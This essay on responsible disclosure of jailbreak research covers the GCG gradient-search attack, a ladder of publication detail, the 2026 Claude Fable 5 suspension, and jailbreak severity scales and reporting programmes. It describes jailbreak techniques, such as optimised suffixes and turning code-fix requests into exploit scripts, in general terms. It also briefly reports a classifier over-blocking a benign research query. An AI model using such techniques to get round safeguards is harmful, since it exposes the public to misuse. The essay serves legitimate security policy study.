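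In this invented example, the argument that any dedicated team would have found GCG is a good reason to think that publication gave little to the 20 most capable people, but it does not apply to the other 980. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same criticism of arguments about government disinformation campaigns. They recommend considering all potential wrongdoers, including those with less expertise and computing power.

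Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because a company can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

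Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits human behavior. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. This reason applies less to jailbreaks, because developers can change the model and safeguards that contain the flaw. Jailbreaks are therefore closer to software flaws, but only if an effective fix exists and can reach the copies of the model that people would misuse.

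### Do the conditions hold for jailbreaks?

A company that runs a model itself can fix a flaw for every user with one change. When people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't make them install a fix, and someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to switch to a safer version. Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model can still help the developer train the next one, but copies of the old model stay vulnerable.

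Whether an effective fix exists is less clear. Blocking a string leaves in place the weakness that the search exploited, and Zou and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully solve the underlying problem. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They disagree with Google because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in companies acting on outside reports.

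FAR.AI's results partly support both views. No universal jailbreak worked on the strongest models, so good safeguards can stop a wide range of known techniques. But Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences. A company may block a string in a day and retrain a filter within weeks, but a short delay in publication does not give it time to build new layers. The study also excluded gradient search, so its results don't show whether the same safeguards would stop an optimised attack.

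Attackers can obtain some of the knowledge without research papers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the successful jailbreaks in FAR.AI's study used techniques a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models. These reports are evidence that dangerous people want to learn the techniques, but they do not show that such people use gradient search or learn from academic papers.

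It is harder to judge how soon attackers would have found GCG on their own, but publication probably brought the attack forward by months rather than years. AutoPrompt, a very similar search, had existed since 2020 and nobody had published a jailbreak based on it, but suitable targets were scarce for most of that time. Carlini and colleagues also predicted a better text search only a month before GCG appeared.

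Withholding something can also prompt other people to recreate it. When OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious person could do the same. But the students had skills that many would-be attackers lack, so the delay could still have stopped some people.

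The case for openness is strongest where outsiders have checked published results. Because the 2023 procedure was public, Meade and colleagues could repeat it, and they found that suffixes transferred much less reliably than the original results suggested. Other researchers used GCG to test filters and training methods, and in several cases found weaknesses. Without publication, a large company might still have discovered GCG by itself, but most of these outsiders would have had nothing to test. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a page by Zou, Wang and colleagues on the website of the security company Gray Swan, credits their paper with starting a "gold rush" of research on jailbreaks and defences. They have an interest in this account, but the later work on defences supports it.

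*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar case for JailbreakBench, a public collection used to compare attacks. The code for most attacks is already public, so malicious users can create jailbreaks anyway, and developers can make models more robust by training them on known jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench team gave its results and attack material to leading AI companies before the public release.

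Publishing a defence also carries a risk, because attackers can study it. In the 2025 retest, the attack on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew about the defence. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a related problem with Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. After its creators removed the articles that their detector could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect. But MELON was already weak against attackers who didn't know how it worked, and secrecy would have hidden that weakness from its users too.

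Publishing the GCG method probably helped defenders more than attackers. Its value for testing is well documented, while its suffixes transfer poorly to many newer models and simple filters can detect them. There is much less evidence about attackers, because nobody has systematically measured how often they use the method. The balance could change if a later method produced fluent strings that transferred reliably.

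### Many small contributions

Several of the papers justify publication on the grounds that they add little to what is already public. Even if this is true of each paper, their combined effect can be large. If ten papers in turn each reduce the compute needed for an attack by a fifth, the attack ends up needing about 11% of the original compute.

Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend that researchers ignore the arguments that another group would soon publish the same work or that a paper is only incremental. They suggest researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This test is demanding, but it does not always favour secrecy. If everyone had withheld attack methods, outsiders could not have found the errors in early claims about GCG or shown that many defences fail. A rule for the whole field might allow researchers to publish general methods but restrict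 tools and strings that work on current systems.

### A ladder of detail

Shevlane and Dafoe observe that researchers can choose between releasing basic insights, detailed results, code and easy-to-use tools. The ladder below applies this idea to jailbreaks. It is an analysis of likely effects, not an established standard.

| What researchers publish | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains | Can a developer still respond? |
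|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | A reason to investigate and to rely less on the model | A reason to search, and perhaps the name of a weak target | Yes, if the researchers share the details privately |
| The principle | An explanation that may suggest general defences | A starting point for experts | Usually, because attackers still have to develop a method |
| The full procedure | The ability to repeat the test and try it on other defences | A method that a skilled programmer can build | On a hosted model, but a lasting fix may take months |
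| Settings and code | Faster and more exact checks | A tool for people who could not build one | On a hosted model, but with less time before misuse begins |
| Working strings | Examples for training filters and checking fixes | Immediate use without expertise or a search | Blocking is quick on a hosted model, but variants may still work |
| Harmful outputs | Evidence of severity and a check on the judge | Possibly the dangerous information itself | No, because fixing the model does not withdraw the information |

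None of these responses protects copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

Danger does not increase evenly down the table. A string that works on a hosted model may be useless a day later, while code can keep producing new ones. On a downloaded model, a working string keeps working for as long as someone has the copy, so the decision whether to publish a string depends on who controls the model.

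Releasing one item can also undo much of the benefit of withholding another. *REPRO*, for example, withholds its attacks but publishes its code. Running the code to produce attacks takes time, money and skill, which deters some people but will not stop a capable attacker.

Harmful outputs are the hardest material to justify publishing. A success rate and a description of the judge give ordinary readers most of what they need, and experts can examine dangerous answers privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period.

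Delaying publication until a jailbreak is fixed is useful only if the fix covers more than the reported prompt. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording but not the underlying technique. A developer should therefore test variants before agreeing that the original is safe to publish, because if only the exact wording is blocked, publication may show attackers what to adapt.

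### Checking a claim when the attack is private

Withholding an attack makes it harder to check whether the attack works, so a researcher could exaggerate a result or make a mistake without anyone else knowing. This is a serious objection because the measured success rate of the same attack can vary widely depending on the judge, and an outside test did not reproduce JBShield's reported success against adaptive attacks.

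Sharing the attack privately with an independent evaluator answers much of this objection. The evaluator can run the prompts, rescore the answers and report whether the claimed success rate holds up, without publishing the prompts. A developer can make the same checks, but has a reason to play down flaws in its own product. The evaluator should test a hosted model before the developer fixes it, or keep access to the old version, because an attack that fails after the fix may show only that the fix worked.

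Readers can also check part of a claim without seeing any prompts if the researchers report, as Timm and colleagues did, which model version they tested and how often the judge made mistakes.

FAR.AI offers its unredacted report privately to "established security researchers", which may exclude a newcomer who would have spotted an error. Giving more people access makes checking easier but increases the risk of a leak. If 50 people receive an attack and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%.

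Developers also have to act on the reports they receive. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how its team submitted a report to OpenAI on 20 May 2026 and provided a transcript of a successful attack on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and passed the findings to the responsible teams at the company. The team also wrote to individual safety researchers listed on Anthropic's papers, but only one answered. The team delayed releasing its findings to give the companies time, because it considered the attack difficult to fix.

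## Reporting and rating jailbreaks after the Claude Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and restored it about two and a half weeks later. It published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks and opened a new channel for reporting them. None of the public accounts connects this jailbreak with gradient search, but someone who finds a jailbreak that way has to use the same reporting channels, and developers may come to rate it on the same kind of scale.

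### The suspension

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had allegedly got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code that exploits them. On 12 June, the government responded by placing Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (Satter, 2026) reports that the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

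Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June and restored access on 1 July. Accounts differ on whether the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days, probably because some count to the announcement and others to the day access returned.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that monitors conversations and blocks those that look dangerous. Resilient Cyber reports that it stops the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, independently verified the result. This is good evidence that Anthropic blocked that technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier handles others. Broader evidence comes from FAR.AI, which found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 that summer, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

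### A dispute about what the jailbreak did

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and another Anthropic model, Opus, to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code and manually turned the output, in several steps, into scripts that test the fixes.

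The requests were in plain English and people carried out the steps by hand, so this does not resemble a gradient search. Outsiders could not have computed Fable 5's gradients anyway.

According to Resilient Cyber, the government worried that a jailbreak could give the wrong people access to a powerful model's hacking abilities. Anthropic described the case as borderline and said it involved routine defensive work. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. Willison agrees with Moussouris that the ban was absurd.

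The "exploitation code" in one account and the test scripts in the other may be the same thing. A script that tests a fix usually tries to trigger the flaw, so it can also trigger it on unpatched computers. If the flaw is publicly known, such a script gives an attacker little new. The planted flaws are a better test of whether a model can find something unfamiliar, but the result depends on how well the researchers hid them.

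How serious the jailbreak is therefore depends largely on whether attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic provided the main evidence that they could, and it had a strong interest in having the suspension lifted.

Anthropic's published rules may also explain why the second request worked. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Writing exploits is high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's classifiers should block, but fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign. A request to fix code can look harmless even if someone later uses the answer to build an attack.

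Blocking more requests would reduce this problem but inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic already blocks many low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its writer set off a classifier by asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and the service switched him to an older model.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

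The dispute showed that there was no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were four times as serious, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

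An assessor scores four properties and adds up the scores to find the level.

| Property | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do as much | The model gives expert-level help that could cause severe harm |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
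| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that makes them all worse.

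The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it is used. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but it would provide no capability gain now because every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would also provide no capability gain and would rate CJS-0 unless an assessor chose to raise the rating. A government that disputed the tests could still rate it higher. The scale makes it clearer what the two sides disagree about, but they would need tests that both accept to settle it.

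### Scoring an optimised string

Suppose a team spends months finding a string that makes a closed model give expert-level help with several unrelated kinds of cyberattack, and no other available tool gives the same help. Anyone can paste the string into a request and it works the first time, but the team has told only the developer. The table shows how the scores would change if the string became public, and then if other widely available models could give the same help.

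| Property | String kept private | String posted online | Other models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest | Highest | 0 |
| Breadth | Highest | Highest | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Highest | Highest | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Highest | Not scored |
| Result | Lower total than if posted | CJS-4 | CJS-0 |

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while help with an attack that common tutorials already explain rates CJS-0.

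Breadth depends on the number of distinct tasks and targets a jailbreak works on, so a string that works on many requests would not necessarily score highly. A set of cyber requests with as many near-duplicates as AdvBench could make a narrow jailbreak look universal.

Capability gain is also a stricter measure than the success rates in many attack papers, which can count wrong answers as successes. Under Anthropic's rules, wrong answers lower the capability gain if an attacker needs expert knowledge to tell which answers are useful.

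Automation can raise two of the scores, discoverability and ease of weaponization. Discoverability would be high, even for strings that nobody had found yet, if anyone could find working strings by running a public program that needs little compute. It would be low if the search took months of specialist work. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) describes ease of weaponization as depending partly on whether someone can turn the technique into an automated tool. Anthropic assumes that the attacker already has the jailbreak when it scores this property, so a string that took months to find can still get the highest score.

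Optimised strings might also qualify for a higher level, because blocking one string does not remove the weakness behind it.

A jailbreak reported privately gets a lower discoverability score than one posted online. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if developers fix jailbreaks in order of severity, it could also reward researchers for going public.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

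In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scheme. It is open for comment until 21 December 2026, according to Kumari's *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the scheme before then.

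The scheme scores four properties from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The invented string would score 3 each for gain, scope and deployment. It would score 0 for discovery if the search required a very large amount of computation or special access, for a total of 9 out of 12. Posting the string online would raise the discovery score to 3 and the total to 12.

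The top scores differ somewhat in meaning from Anthropic's. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as the model would be without safeguards. It scores 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, so one that works in ten categories scores no higher than one that works in two.

Capability gain matters most in both schemes. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum uses it as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, and compares jailbreaks with the tools available at the time. A score of 0 means that the developer should deal with the jailbreak through ordinary policies and security ratings, though it may still be harmful. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's scheme strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write it.

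The Frontier Model Forum had already acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) that it can be hard to set thresholds for advanced cyber risks and assess models against them.

Another problem is that neither jailbreak scheme directly scores what the model can control. A jailbreak is much more dangerous if the model can control a company's computers than if it only answers customers' questions. CVSS, the best-known system for rating ordinary software flaws, has a similar gap. It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, but Resilient Cyber points out that these scores alone are a poor guide to which flaws to fix first, because they leave out whether attackers are using a flaw and what the affected computer does.

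Resilient Cyber also argues that companies should not own the scale that measures flaws in their own products. It would prefer to leave the work to OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader rating system for AI flaws. The writer is a founding member of that project, so he has an interest in the outcome, but companies that own such a scale do have the conflict of interest he describes.

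### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

A rating is useful only if the finding reaches someone who can act on it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that it often does not. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that most available programmes strictly limited publication.

| Programme, August 2026 | Who can report | May the researcher publish? |
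|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic, the same risks | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, after coordinating the timing |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | No formal programme for jailbreaks | No agreed terms |

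OpenAI has a separate reward programme for security flaws in ChatGPT, but El lado del mal noted in July that the programme still excluded jailbreaks.

Anthropic's cyber programme, on the flaw-reporting platform HackerOne, is the most open of these. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. However, the programme does not pay them and covers only one model and one kind of harm.

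The other companies offer researchers only informal ways to report jailbreaks. Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave received no acknowledgement when they tried this, and found no way to describe a general technique. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, offers an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing more can't know whether the model is still dangerous.

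Personal contacts help somewhat. Gleave reports that developers listen to his organisation, FAR.AI, but that they dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. The two rating schemes could reduce disputes about severity, at least for cyber jailbreaks, but neither gives developers a deadline. By contrast, Satter reports that in June 2026 the US cyber defence agency gave government officials three days to deal with serious software flaws in their networks.

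### Why the agreements restrict publication

Developers have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until they fix it, since anyone who sees it can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to restrictions that continue after the fix, which they think protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

The restrictions can also stop warnings from reaching other companies. If a jailbreak works on several developers' models, the agreements do not clearly allow someone who reported it to one developer to tell the others. The Frontier Model Forum's private channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities (Meserole, 2026) could help, but a member company would have to choose to pass the jailbreak on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

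Anthropic describes its rewards for universal jailbreaks as part of a wider system that includes monitoring public forums and black markets for signs of new ones. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has also argued that researchers might sell jailbreaks to criminals if they had no well-paid, legitimate way to report them. This is a reason to pay for reports, but not a reason for researchers to stay silent after the developer has fixed the problem.

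Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that Anthropic made its cyber programme more open because the suspension put the company under pressure. The timing supports this, but the type of harm may also be a reason. Anthropic notes that security experts have long believed that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Publishing a model's instructions for a biological weapon would give defenders no similar advantage. That would justify withholding the instructions indefinitely, but not withholding every fact about how a researcher obtained them.

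Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from even acknowledging reports, because a written record could later help prove that a company knew about a danger. This motive is plausible, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who raised the concern in 2024, but they do not show that it caused any particular company to ignore a report.

In the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks, rate them, and warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers could publish after a limited period for fixes. The organisation would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and still depends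 on developers choosing to respond.

### Decisions left to authors

Researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's programme for biological and similar risks agree not to publish without permission. Researchers who report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 agree to coordinate the publication date. The severity scales neither forbid nor require publication, but a jailbreak is rated as more serious when it is easier to obtain, so publishing it can raise its rating.

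A new search method fits poorly into this system. The programmes take reports of jailbreaks in particular models, whereas a method such as the greedy coordinate gradient attack or gradient prediction could produce many jailbreaks in models from many developers. Its inventors could report every string they find and keep their promises about disclosure timing, but they would still have to decide for themselves whether to release the code.

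Researchers working on open-weight models have even less guidance, because the developer may have no reporting channel and cannot fix downloaded copies. A rating could still help them judge a particular string, but it would have to account for what else those models can do. If anyone can remove a model's refusals by retraining it, a string that does the same may add little to what an attacker can already do.
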